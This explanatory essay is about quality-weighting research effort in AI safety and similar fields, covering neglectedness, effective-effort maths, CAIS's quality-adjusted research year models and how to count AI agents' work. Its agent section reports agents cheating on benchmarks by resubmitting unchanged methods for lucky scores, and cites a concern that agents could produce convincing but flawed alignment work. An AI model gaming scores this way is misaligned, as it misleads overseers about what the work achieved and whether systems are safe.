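# How to weight research effort by quality: methods for AI safety and other small fields

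## What a quality weight is and when it changes the answer

A quality weight expresses how much one unit of research effort (a person, an hour or a dollar) contributes to a problem, relative to an agreed reference unit. Funders and career advisers often ask how much work a problem already receives. The easiest figure to find is the nominal effort, a plain count of researchers or of dollars per year. A count of researchers gives a doctoral student working on a side issue the same weight as the head of the field's most productive group. Effective effort is the total after multiplying each unit by its quality weight.

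The difference matters most in small fields whose members disagree about what the field is. One example is AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. An AI safety researcher may believe that most of her colleagues' work has little bearing on the dangers she has in mind, and they may think the same of hers.

### Why anyone counts existing effort

People use the count to measure neglectedness, which is how little effort a problem already receives, and as a guide to what more effort would achieve. This assumes diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so the thousandth researcher has less to contribute than the tenth. For example, mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pursue it, so a new donor may have little to add.

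The best-known way to put this into numbers is a framework of three factors. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources), traces it to Holden Karnofsky's work around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, developed a quantitative version in late 2014. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours presents that version in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It splits the good that one more person does into three ratios:

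good done / extra person = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort / extra person)

The first ratio is scale, the good that a full solution would do. The second is solvability, which 80,000 Hours used to score qualitatively and now defines as the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. The third is neglectedness, which is 1/N in a field of N people. Multiplying the three ratios cancels the intermediate units.

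80,000 Hours itself points out that, in this framework, a small count is good news only if others have stayed away for bad reasons. If they looked at the problem and found no way to make progress, the small count is a warning. Anyone who can estimate directly what the next grant will achieve doesn't need the count.

In *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, Oesterheld (2017) separates three meanings of "neglected". It can mean that more resources would open up more promising work on a cause, that one cares about the cause far more than the rest of society does, or that few people and dollars go to it. Only the first is close to what we need to know to make a decision. The other two are proxies, and Oesterheld expects that most people use them because they are easier to measure. He argues that it is difficult to infer the first from the proxies, because the curve of diminishing returns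 can differ in scale and shape between causes. Sixty researchers might exhaust one narrow technical question but make little progress toward curing a disease. Quality weights improve the count of people and dollars, but they don't measure the curve.

### Effective effort, with an invented field

The formula is a weighted sum:

E = sum of (effort × relevance weight × skill weight)

A quality weight has two parts. The relevance weight reflects how much the topic bears on the problem, and the skill weight reflects how productive the person or team is on that topic. The weighted total of effort, E, is measured in units of reference effort, the kind that gets weight 1. In a set of 2023 models for the Center for AI Safety, the unit is called the quality-adjusted research year.

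| Group | People | Relevance weight | Skill weight | Quality weight per person | Effective effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 20 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Middle | 50 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Fringe | 30 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Whole field | 100 | | | 0.68 (average) | 68 |

The fringe makes up 30 percent of the headcount and about 4 percent of the effective effort. The core makes up a fifth of the headcount and 59 percent of the effective effort. (Somebody with another view of what is relevant would fill in the third column quite differently.)

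Discounting 100 people to 68 units of work would rarely reorder a list of causes, even if it did mean that the field is 47 percent more neglected than it looks (1/68 against 1/100). 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness on a logarithmic scale where two points represent a factor of ten. A problem with 100 full-time staff gets an 8, and one with 68 would get about 8.3. 80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when total scores differ by 4 points or more, and a discount would have to cut the count a hundredfold to move a score that far.

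But the conclusion is wrong for a more basic reason, which is that the next researcher may need a discount too.

### When the discount cancels

Let B(E) be the share of the problem that E units of effective effort solve. One more person of weight q adds q units, so the share rises by roughly q times the slope of the curve, B′(E). Multiply and divide by E:

gain = [E × B′(E)] × (q / E) = [E × B′(E)] × q / (q̄ × N)

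Here N is the number of people and q̄ is their average weight, so q̄ × N = E. The bracket is solvability, the gain per proportional increase in effort. The remaining fraction, q / (q̄ × N), is the proportional increase in effort from one person. If we halve our estimate of everyone's quality, including the newcomer's, q and q̄ both halve and the fraction stays the same. Any discount applied equally to everyone cancels in this way, so weighting by quality only multiplies the headcount figure, 1/N, by q / q̄.

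In the invented field, a newcomer of weight 0.5 therefore counts for 0.5 / 0.68 = 0.74 of an average member. A newcomer to the core, with weight 2, counts for 2.9 average members, and one who joins the fringe counts for 0.15. A newcomer of average quality counts for 1, so the headcount gives the right answer for her, even though it is a poor description of the field.

This holds as long as the bracket doesn't change when the discount is applied, which isn't obvious. If the people in a field are weaker, a newcomer is likely to be weaker too, so she adds less. But her predecessors have also made less progress, so more of the easy work is left for her. The two effects cancel exactly if returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort solves the same additional share of the problem.

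Cotton-Barratt gives an argument for expecting each doubling of cumulative effort in a research field to produce roughly the same benefit. Suppose a field contains many separate problems, with difficulties spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude and benefits that have little to do with difficulty, and that people solve the easiest ones first. Each order of magnitude of difficulty then contains a similar number of problems, with a similar total benefit, but they take ten times as much effort to solve as those in the one before. Each tenfold increase in cumulative effort therefore produces about the same benefit, and the same reasoning applies to each doubling. He finds similar behaviour when people choose the problems with the most benefit per unit of effort, provided the benefits don't vary too widely.

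Under logarithmic returns, a 1 percent increase in effort achieves about 1.44 percent of what a doubling achieves, because effort early in the doubling achieves more than effort late in it. Estimating the gain from that increase as 1 percent of the gain from a doubling therefore understates it. The estimate is too low by the same factor for every problem with logarithmic returns, so this does not affect comparisons between such problems.

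### When it does not cancel

The most common failure is that the marginal unit, the next researcher or dollar that a decision would add, does not resemble the average one. A training programme adds beginners, a fellowship for established scientists adds people from the core, and a funder with a ranked list of applications spends its last dollar on the weakest project it funds. In all these cases q / q̄ is the number to get right, and a few people can dominate q̄. 80,000 Hours suggests that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. The median weight in the invented field is 0.5, so somebody at 100 times the median would have a weight of 50. Adding one such person raises effective effort from 68 to 118 and the average weight to 1.17, so a single judgement about one person lowers the newcomer of weight 0.5 from 0.74 of an average member to 0.43.

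Another difficulty arises when someone reads solvability off a curve that depends on absolute effort. The clearest case is a problem with no diminishing returns. Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) gives the example of a huge pile of rubbish in the backyard, which people can remove at a roughly constant cost per load. Slow workers don't leave easier loads for those who come later, because every load is equally hard. A worker who carries half as much is therefore worth half as much, and the quality discount applies in full.

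Many real curves may lie between the straight line and the logarithm. In a common family of curves, the slope is proportional to E^(−η), where η = 0 gives the straight line and η = 1 the logarithm. If everyone's weight falls by a common factor c, the value of an average newcomer changes by the factor c^(1−η). *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* (2024) reports that Open Philanthropy used η = 0.375 in 2021 to model the returns of GiveWell, which recommends charities. If the average weight falls from 1 to 0.68, as in the invented field, an average newcomer is worth 0.79 times what the headcount implies with η = 0.375, compared with 0.68 times on the straight line and 1 times on the logarithm. With η = 2, a steeper curve than the logarithm, the factor is 1.47, so learning of the field's poor quality would make joining it *more* attractive. The 0.375 describes grants to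 charities, and using it for research would need a separate justification. The same source notes that Open Philanthropy tends to treat the returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default.

Even Cotton-Barratt's own models fit logarithmic returns only loosely towards the end of a field. In one of them, people work in parallel on 100 problems of equal benefit, each taking 5 percent more work than the last. Under logarithmic returns, the marginal value of effort would halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units, but in the model it fell by a factor of only about 1.4. So if 2,000 nominal units were really 1,000 effective ones, an average newcomer would be worth about 0.7 times the headcount estimate, whereas under logarithmic returns the two would be equal. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9 and the discrepancy nearly vanished. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the distortion matters much in practice, because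 more work in a field usually turns up more questions.

The opposite can happen early in a field, when extra resources may achieve little until the total passes a threshold. A commenter on Kwa's post gives the example of the COVID vaccine, where going from $1 million to $2 million at the outset would not have appreciably raised the chance of solving the problem, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. With such a threshold, the difference between 100 and 68 effective units matters a good deal. An essay by Saulius Šimčikas, listed in EA Forum's *Neglectedness*, makes the related point that the cost of setting up in a very new cause may offset the advantage of being early.

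Quality weights also matter when estimating solvability from a field's growth. Suppose the twenty core researchers founded the invented field and the other eighty came later. Nominal effort rose fivefold, from 20 to 100, while effective effort rose from 40 to 68, a factor of 1.7. If the field solved 7 percent of its problem in the meantime, the nominal figures give 3 percent per doubling of effort, since five is 2.3 doublings. The effective figures give 9 percent, since 1.7 is less than 0.8 of a doubling. Using headcount therefore makes the problem look three times harder than it is. But the eighty latecomers had an average weight of only 0.35, about half the average for the whole field. If the next person resembles them, her contribution will be roughly one and a half times the headcount estimate.

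Some evidence suggests that the average quality of contributors falls as a field grows. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number. In young fields, the first-rate group grew like the square root of the total, so a field with four times as many people had twice as many first-rate contributors. In mature fields it grew like the logarithm, which is slower still. If first-rate contributors have most of the quality weight, the average weight per person falls in both cases. Cotton-Barratt isn't sure how well the number of first-rate contributors tracks progress, and the same doubt applies to using it to estimate effective effort.

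### Counting low quality twice

Most people who estimate solvability think of the field as they know it, including its weaker members. If they say that doubling the field would solve 10 percent of the problem, that figure already reflects the field's average weight of 0.68. If progress is proportional to the weighted effort added, an average newcomer to the field of a hundred solves 0.1 percent of the problem, and a newcomer of weight 0.5 solves 0.074 percent. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.5 to get 0.05 percent is an easy mistake, which discounts the newcomer's contribution for her own lower quality and then again for everyone else's. An analyst can avoid it by asking for the effect of doubling the field *with the same mix of people*, and dividing each weight by the average before using it.

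The same mistake can happen with relevance. 80,000 Hours distinguishes direct effort, which is deliberate work on a problem, from indirect effort, which helps by accident. For instance, very little research aims at the causes of ageing, but a great deal of biomedical research touches on them. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and accounts for indirect effort in its solvability estimate, since doubling direct effort won't achieve much if most of the useful work happens indirectly. It says a weighted count of all effort should give roughly the same answer, provided the same count is used in both factors.

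For example, suppose there are 65 effective units of direct work on ageing and 650 units of indirect work. Doubling the direct work raises the total of 715 by 9 percent, so the solvability for direct work is 9 percent of the solvability for the whole. Dividing that lower solvability by 65 gives the same result for one extra unit as dividing the full solvability by 715. But a rater who counts only the 65 units and still uses the full solvability will overestimate the next researcher's usefulness by a factor of eleven.

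### What the weights have to be like

This arithmetic is valid only if a person of weight 2 is worth four people of weight 0.5. That requires a ratio scale, on which "three times as much" has a meaning, as it does for length in metres. A rating from 1 to 5 fixes only an order. Suppose raters give the core a 5, the middle a 3 and the fringe a 1. The average is 2.8, and a newcomer to the fringe counts for 0.36 of an average member. If the same form were labelled 0 to 4, the same judgements would give an average of 1.8, and the fringe newcomer would count for zero. With the weights in the table, she counted for 0.15.

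Multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves q / q̄ unchanged, so any reference unit will do. This is also why a logarithmic score can work. On the 80,000 Hours scale, two points always mean a factor of ten, so anyone can convert the scores to ratios. Scores from a form with five boxes can't be converted this way unless its designer specifies the ratios between boxes.

A method that produces ratios can still produce bad ones. Its reliability is the degree to which it gives the same weights when repeated with other raters, at another time or in another form. If a rater puts the skill of the core at 2 in March and at 1 in September, with no new information in between, effective effort falls from 68 to 48. The newcomer with a weight of 0.5 then goes from 0.74 times the average member's weight to 1.04 times, so a funder who wanted only above-average people would reverse the decision.

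Validity is how closely the weights track the contribution they are meant to measure. Five raters who all count publications might agree exactly, which would make their weights perfectly reliable, but they would put a researcher whose only paper settled the field's main question at the bottom. Agreement is much easier to check than validity because the true contribution of a piece of research may take decades to become clear, if it ever does.

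Manipulability is how easily someone with a stake can move the weights without changing the quality of the work. Suppose the thirty people on the fringe spend an afternoon rewriting their project descriptions in the vocabulary of the core, and a rater raises their relevance from 0.1 to 0.5. Effective effort rises from 68 to 80. The framework around the weights can also be manipulated, since 80,000 Hours notes that a motivated person can make a problem look more or less pressing by redrawing its boundaries. Whoever raises money for the field as a whole gains if its effective effort looks small, because the field then seems neglected, but each researcher in it gains if her own weight looks large.

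## Choosing the unit and the factors to multiply

Before rating any researchers, anyone designing a set of quality weights has to choose what the weights apply to, what gets weight 1, and which factors to multiply. They also have to decide whether a weight should reflect what one could expect of the work beforehand or how it turned out, and whether to count all of a person's work or only the part that wouldn't have happened otherwise. These choices can change the result by a factor of a hundred or more.

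### People, hours, projects, papers or dollars

Most counts start with people because organisations list their staff. But a headcount gives the same weight to someone who works on AI safety one day a week as to someone who works on it five, and a person with two topics needs two relevance weights. Counting hours solves both problems if the hours are recorded. Projects suit relevance weights best, since each project has its own topic, but they can take anywhere from a weekend to a decade.

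Papers are public and dated, so they are easy to sample, but counting them measures output rather than effort. A difficult field that produces few papers from a lot of work will look neglected in a paper count, and a funder should respond to neglect and difficulty in opposite ways.

Funders allocate dollars, and a budget includes spending on computing power, which a headcount leaves out. But a dollar buys far more research time from a student than from a senior scientist, so a weight per dollar and a weight per year of work can differ widely for the same person.

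### The quality-adjusted research year

The fullest public example of such a unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY, from the models that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, commissioned to compare programmes that draw people into AI safety research. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) defines it in seven parts:

- It is a year of research labour, meaning 40 hours a week for 50 weeks.
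- A research scientist does the work.
- Her ability is average for the machine learning research community.
- Her topic is as relevant as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI models withstand inputs designed to fool them.
- She works at the peak productivity of her career.
- She does all the work now rather than later.
- She stays in the AI profession.

Work that departs from this description counts for more or less than one QARY. The weight of a role is the rate at which the modellers would trade hours of work in that role for hours of otherwise similar work by a research scientist. They define the weights for ability and relevance in the same way. Because each weight is a rate of exchange, the weights are on a ratio scale from the start.

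The modellers then add up a career:

QARYs per participant = role × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt

Here t is the number of years since the programme began. Role and ability stay outside the integral because the modellers hold them constant over time. Role, ability and productivity together make up the skill weight in the effective-effort formula. The time discount and the probability of staying account for timing and attrition, so an analyst who only wants this year's effective effort can leave them out.

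In the simplest example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist who works on adversarial robustness from year 2 to year 60. Without the programme, each would work on something with relevance 0. Each participant then adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme produces 11.6, and its cost-effectiveness is 58 QARYs per million dollars.

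The main weights in the models are as follows.

| Factor | Weights |
|---|---|
| Role | Professor 10, research scientist 1, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| Relevance | Power aversion 100, trojans 10, adversarial robustness 1, some other topics 0 |
| Ability | About 0.9 to 1.5 for student programmes, 10 for a hand-picked researcher |
| Time discount | 20 percent for each year of delay |

(Trojans are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in an AI model and sets off with a trigger. Research on power aversion tries to make AI systems avoid seeking power.)

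The professor's weight tends to dominate the total. In a field of 5 professors, 20 scientists, 25 engineers and 50 PhD students, all equally able and working on the same topic, effective effort is 50 + 20 + 2.5 + 5 = 77.5, and the professors supply 65 percent of it. If professors counted for 3 instead of 10, the total would fall to 42.5 and their share to 35 percent. Also, if a professor is worth ten scientists partly because she supervises students, giving her a weight of 10 and then adding her students counts some of their work twice.

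Raters also need to be able to picture the reference unit. The average machine learning researcher is familiar enough, but the average changes as the community grows, so weights from 2023 and 2026 may use different baselines.

### A scientist on trojans for one year

To put their results in context, the modellers added two hypothetical grants. One pays a talented scientist $500,000 to spend a year on trojans instead of a topic with relevance 0. She has ten times the average ability. The calculation begins

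10 (relevance) × 10 (ability) × 1 (role) × 1 year = 100

and the model gives 84 QARYs. A reply in the comments attributes the gap to discounting and productivity. With a discount of 20 percent a year, work spread over the first year is worth about 0.9 of work done at once, which brings 100 down to 90. The rest of the way to 84 takes another factor of about 0.94.

The other grant pays a PhD student with the same ability and topic $250,000 over five years, and comes to only 8.7 QARYs. The reply roughly estimates this as 100 × 0.5 for productivity × 0.1 for the role × 5 years × 0.5 for the discount. That makes 12.5, and the reply attributes the difference to rough numbers. But a 20 percent annual discount averages 0.6 over five years rather than 0.5, so the product should be 15. To get 8.7, the student's average productivity would have to be closer to 0.3 than 0.5, unless some other factor lowers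 the total.

These two grants also show how much the choice between years and dollars matters. Per year, the scientist produces 84 QARYs and the student 1.7, a ratio of 48. Per million dollars, the scientist produces 170 and the student 35. The ratio falls to 5 because the student costs a tenth as much per year. Someone estimating a field's effective effort needs the per-year ratio, while a funder choosing between the two grants needs the per-dollar ratio.

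Readers found the baselines hard to believe. One expected funding a single researcher to be worth far fewer adjusted years. Another worked out that multiplying the two tens gives a factor of 100, and a reply confirmed this. The baselines are surprising partly because it is easy to forget that the unit is an average machine learning researcher on a topic of modest relevance. Readers also asked why the scientist is worth so much more than the student. oliver z, a commenter who also advertised job openings at CAIS, answered that in the model the average scientist is worth about ten times as much as the average PhD at graduation. He thought this fitted how selective scientist jobs are, and that citation counts would suggest an even larger gap.

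One reader questioned the factor of ten for ability. He searched the published code and found the ability variables set to 1 in every parameter file, and the average he printed out was also 1. Nobody replied to him in the thread. The modellers presumably applied the factor somewhere else, since they could not have reached the total of 84 without it. The question still matters because, with an ability of 1, the scientist on trojans would produce 17 QARYs per million dollars instead of 170. MLSS, a discontinued summer course on machine learning safety with a score of 19, would then slightly beat her instead of trailing by a factor of nine.

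### Judging people before or after the work

In a footnote, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* explains why its ability weights for students are so close to 1. It might be reasonable to say that ability varies by several orders of magnitude once publication records are available, but the modellers might be much less confident beforehand. Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd draw the same distinction in *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021). Measured after the fact, achievement in fields like science is highly concentrated, but how much of that anyone could have predicted is a separate and harder question.

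Suppose a funder has a hundred applicants, one of whom will turn out to be worth 50 and the others 0.5 each. If the funder can't use the applications to tell them apart, each applicant should get the average weight, which is about 1. If the funder can narrow the exceptional one down to a group of ten, each member of that group should get about 5.5 and everyone else 0.5. The spread of the weights should therefore depend on both how much people differ and how well the funder can predict those differences. For example, the modellers compare giving the talented scientist an ability of 10 to assuming that the programme *reliably* picks unusually productive people.

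Hindsight is appropriate for evaluating past grants, but it distorts a measure of effective effort. If a year of research that produced nothing useful gets a weight of 0, the measure tracks results instead of effort, and a hopeless field looks like one in which hardly anybody has tried.

### Total or counterfactual contribution

The benefit in these models is the expected QARYs with the programme minus the expected QARYs without it. The whole year of the scientist working on trojans counts only because the modellers assume that she would otherwise have worked on something with relevance 0. Her starting figure would be 10 × (10 − 1) = 90 instead of 100 if she would otherwise have worked on adversarial robustness, and zero if she would have worked on trojans anyway.

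A researcher's total contribution can be much larger than the part a program adds. The modellers also evaluated the Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition. They guessed that half of the entering scientists, professors and PhD students already worked on trojans research with relevance 10 and that the other half worked on topics with relevance 0.1, for an average of 5.05. They expected 2 percent of the second half's research to shift to trojans after the competition, raising the average to 5.15. An entrant's total contribution in the years afterwards is therefore about fifty times the contribution credited to the competition.

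A researcher's counterfactual value is also lower if someone else would have done the job nearly as well. In 2026, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania built a calculator for AI safety careers that multiplies a researcher's output by 0.30 to allow for this. The student described that number as a judgment call.

Effective effort should be measured with total QARYs, because the field benefits from everyone's work regardless of who caused it. A decision about the next grant should use counterfactual QARYs, but adding these up across programmes doesn't give the size of the field. If a student needed both a summer course and a stipend to avoid dropping out, each programme can claim her entire career, and the sum counts it twice.

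### How much rests on judgment

The modellers call their assumptions first-pass guesses. They filled in most values second-hand after brief thought, then adjusted them ad hoc for consistency and for differences between CAIS staff and outside practitioners. They didn't get to discuss the values for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for high school students, with its key organisers. One reader asked which critical inputs were CAIS's own views and which came from evidence such as feedback surveys.

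The models add their factors in stages, so it is possible to see what each one does. The figures are QARYs per million dollars.

| Programme | Cost and numbers only | With role weights | With ability and relevance | With productivity, attrition and discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate research stipends | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |
| University student group | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
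| MLSS summer course | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |

The programmes rank in the same order in all four columns. The first column counts every participant equally, so its ranking reflects only the cost per participant, which is around $80,000 for Atlas and $2,000 for the stipends. The later adjustments for quality changed only the gaps between programmes, as they also did for the three programmes for professional researchers that the modellers evaluated. An analyst who only wants a ranking should therefore first check whether cost per participant is enough to determine it.

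The relevance weights are much less certain than this stable order suggests. The modellers point out that a 10 percent chance of moving someone from relevance 0 to 100 has the same value as a 1 percent chance of moving them from 0 to 1,000. They think two plausible views of relevance could give final impact estimates that differ by three orders of magnitude. They got their relevance levels by asking practitioners which topics participants worked on and how the programme might have changed that. They say this isn't a robust method for such an important parameter, and recommend comparing participants' research records before and after the programme with those of a control group.

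The relevance rating given to a topic can largely determine which of two competitions looks better. The modellers compared the trojans prize with an imagined competition on power aversion, and report that moving from a topic of relevance 10 to one of relevance 100 makes the benefit ten times greater. Their estimates differ by even more: 26 QARYs for the trojans prize, at $65,000, and 490 for the power aversion prize, at $50,000.

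The discount rate matters mainly when comparing people at different career stages. At a discount rate of 20 percent a year, one research year today is worth six research years eight years from now, which is roughly when a current undergraduate would finish a PhD. Somebody who thinks research becomes 20 percent more valuable each year, perhaps because the most useful safety work needs more advanced AI models, would value a research year today at only 0.23 of a year eight years from now. The two views differ by a factor of 26 on the value of that student's first year as a scientist. The modellers justify the 20 percent discount rate by arguing that research subfields often grow exponentially at first, so early work is very valuable.

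The unit is easy to misuse if any of its seven parts is left out. A reader comparing AI Safety Camp, a training programme, with the CAIS results assumed that each new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) of work, which gives 333 QARYs per million dollars. Another reader pointed out that with a 20 percent discount even an infinite career is worth only five present years, and that the models value an engineer at a tenth of a scientist. With the discount applied and only half the participants assumed to become scientists, the estimate fell to about 75.

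### Skill weights without rating anyone

Asking experts how good their colleagues are is slow and unpleasant, so some analysts take skill weights from the general distribution of research output. In 1926 Alfred Lotka observed that the number of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1/n². For every hundred authors with one paper there are about 25 with two and one with ten. Svein Kyvik (1989) studied tenured staff at Norwegian universities and found that about 20 percent of them produced half the output, and that the most prolific half produced almost 85 percent. This implies the following weights relative to the average:

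- top fifth: 0.50 / 0.20 = 2.5
- next 30 percent: 0.35 / 0.30 = 1.2
- bottom half: 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.3

An analyst then only has to decide where in the distribution a group belongs. The Pennsylvania student's calculator does this by experience, with a multiplier of 0.30 for the first two years of a career, 0.70 for the third and fourth, and 0.80 from the fifth onward. A graduate with 3.6 working years before the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence produces 2 × 0.30 + 1.6 × 0.70 = 1.7 quality-adjusted years. The reasoning is that juniors cluster in the bottom half of the distribution. But Kyvik's figures describe people with tenure, so they don't show where a new graduate belongs. CAIS gives juniors much less weight. Under its numbers, a PhD student with a role weight of 0.1 who works at half her peak productivity counts as 0.05 of a scientist.

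Economists can use spending and wages to weight researchers by skill. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, 2020) divides research spending by the wage of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers. Someone paid three times that wage because she gets three times as much done counts as three researchers, without anyone having to rate her. By this measure, it takes more than 18 times as many researchers to double the density of computer chips as it did in the early 1970s. A safety field that spends $30 million a year would have 200 effective researchers at a skilled wage of $150,000.

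Weighting researchers by publications or by pay is a problem in AI safety, where nonprofits and AI companies hire from the same pool. Suppose a researcher at a nonprofit earns $150,000 and publishes four papers a year. She then moves to an AI company for $600,000 to do similar work on internal systems that she can't write about. Her weight by publications drops to zero and her weight by pay quadruples, although neither her skill nor her topic has changed. Weighting by publications favours employers that let people publish. Pay reflects what her skills are worth to the company's business, and weighting by it undercounts anyone who accepts a lower salary because she cares about the cause.

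An analyst can reduce these problems by comparing publications only among people with the same kind of employer, and by valuing everyone at the highest salary any employer would offer them. Spending also includes computing power, which the division wrongly counts as staff. Neither shortcut provides a relevance weight, the factor to which the CAIS models were most sensitive.

### When AI agents do part of the research

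All of these methods start from human work. This becomes a poor measure of effort when AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, do part of the research. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI* (2026), about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the most-used internal platform of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, at any given time in August 2026. Safety work received about 12 percent of the computing power for AI-driven research in a sample week in July. If the agents divided in the same proportion, some 3,600 of them were working on safety. By one count, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. Treating each agent as a person would therefore make the field seven times larger because of one company. (Anthropic itself warns that computing power is an imperfect guide to a lab's focus on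 safety, because safety research can take a lot of time without much computing.)

An hour of an agent's work needs its own weight, and the obvious way to find it is to give agents and people the same task. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) came close to doing this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 one alignment failure at a time, such as deception or sycophancy, and had them look for training methods that reduce it in a small AI model. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained the model with each one for about 30 minutes, and saw how it scored on several safety benchmarks. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented.

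People submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Five agents working for 6.4 hours is 32 agent-hours. Compared with a single researcher's eight hours, an agent-hour is worth at least a quarter of a human hour. But the best human idea was the best of about four for each failure, which together took people up to 34 hours. Compared with that total, an agent-hour is worth about one human hour.

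Neither figure is a usable weight. Chen and colleagues don't regard the result as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 noisy results, which biases it upwards. Two of the three authors were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, so independent replication would help. The team also had to monitor the agents, and excluded 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs for cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

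More importantly, the weight would apply only to problems where researchers can use a benchmark to tell good work from bad. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes important tasks that are fuzzy and hard to supervise. Agents could produce work on these tasks that looks compelling but contains errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leading to false confidence that an AI system is safe. An agent-hour spent on such tasks could have a negative weight, which none of the methods above allows for.

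Another approach is to measure what share of the work AI does. Epoch AI, a research organisation, considers the task descriptions in O*NET, a catalogue of about 1,000 US occupations, far too broad to track the automation of AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index that grades the company's research tasks from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction, and at AL4 it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, and more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above.

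These shares don't convert into effective effort. Suppose agents did the 26 percent without supervision, and people spent the time they saved on the remaining work. Output would be 1/0.74 times as large, an increase of 35 percent. But supervision takes time, and "AL3 or above" doesn't show how much the agents helped. The reliability of the grades is also uncertain. Anthropic used its own models to assign them, based on what Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) describes as internal work records, including Slack messages. Switching to a newer grading model could change the index even if the work stayed the same.

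Outsiders can't easily check this. The research nonprofit METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* the following month. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

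For now, the most workable unit is probably the human-equivalent hour, meaning the time a researcher would have needed to get the same useful result unaided. If a researcher spends a day supervising ten agents and finishes work that would have taken her 20 hours alone, the day counts for about 20 hours, no matter how long the agents ran. This is still a little generous, because some of that work may not have been worth doing by hand. In a survey of its staff, Anthropic found that 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work consisted of tasks they wouldn't have done otherwise, such as optional tools and exploratory work. A task that isn't worth five hours of her time shouldn't count as five hours. If such tasks made up 27 percent of her 20 hours, the day is worth between 14.6 and 20 hours.

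An analyst can credit those extra hours to the agents or to the researcher's skill weight, but not to both. The role weights will also need revising. Human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). An hour from someone who can catch the agents' mistakes is then worth more than it was in 2023, even if her job title is engineer and her weight in the CAIS models is 0.1. Counting dollars instead of hours also sets a weight on agents' work. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for an agent's use of the AI model and $150 an hour for a researcher, so dividing spending by a skilled wage treats about 37 agent-hours as one human hour, whatever the task.

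## Structured elicitation from an expert panel

The CAIS modellers got their relevance weights by asking a few practitioners and adjusting the answers by hand. Structured elicitation is a more careful way to collect such judgements. An organiser puts the same questions to several experts, asks how uncertain they are, and combines their answers by a rule everyone knows in advance. The method began with large engineering studies in the 1970s and has since been used for nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets, where people have to make decisions before they have the data.

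### From a question to a combined estimate

The organiser first writes questions that have a true answer, at least in principle. "How relevant is research on trojans?" doesn't qualify, because two experts who give different numbers may only mean different things by "relevant". In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) advise describing, as a thought experiment, a measurement that would be possible in principle even though nobody can carry it out.

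To elicit a relevance weight, we could ask experts to compare two gifts. One donor adds 100 years of average research on adversarial robustness, the reference topic. Another adds n years of equally skilled research on trojans. For what n would the two gifts equally reduce the chance of an AI accident that kills a million people before 2050? An answer of 20 gives trojans a relevance weight of 100/20 = 5. The question specifies the harm, the date, the skill level and the reference unit, and the answers are on a ratio scale.

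Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, give 5 to 12 people as the typical panel size, with diminishing returns beyond that. They recommend a diverse panel because independent errors tend to cancel. In a field with rival schools, diversity matters more than size, since twelve people who learned their views from the same three mentors will mostly make the same errors.

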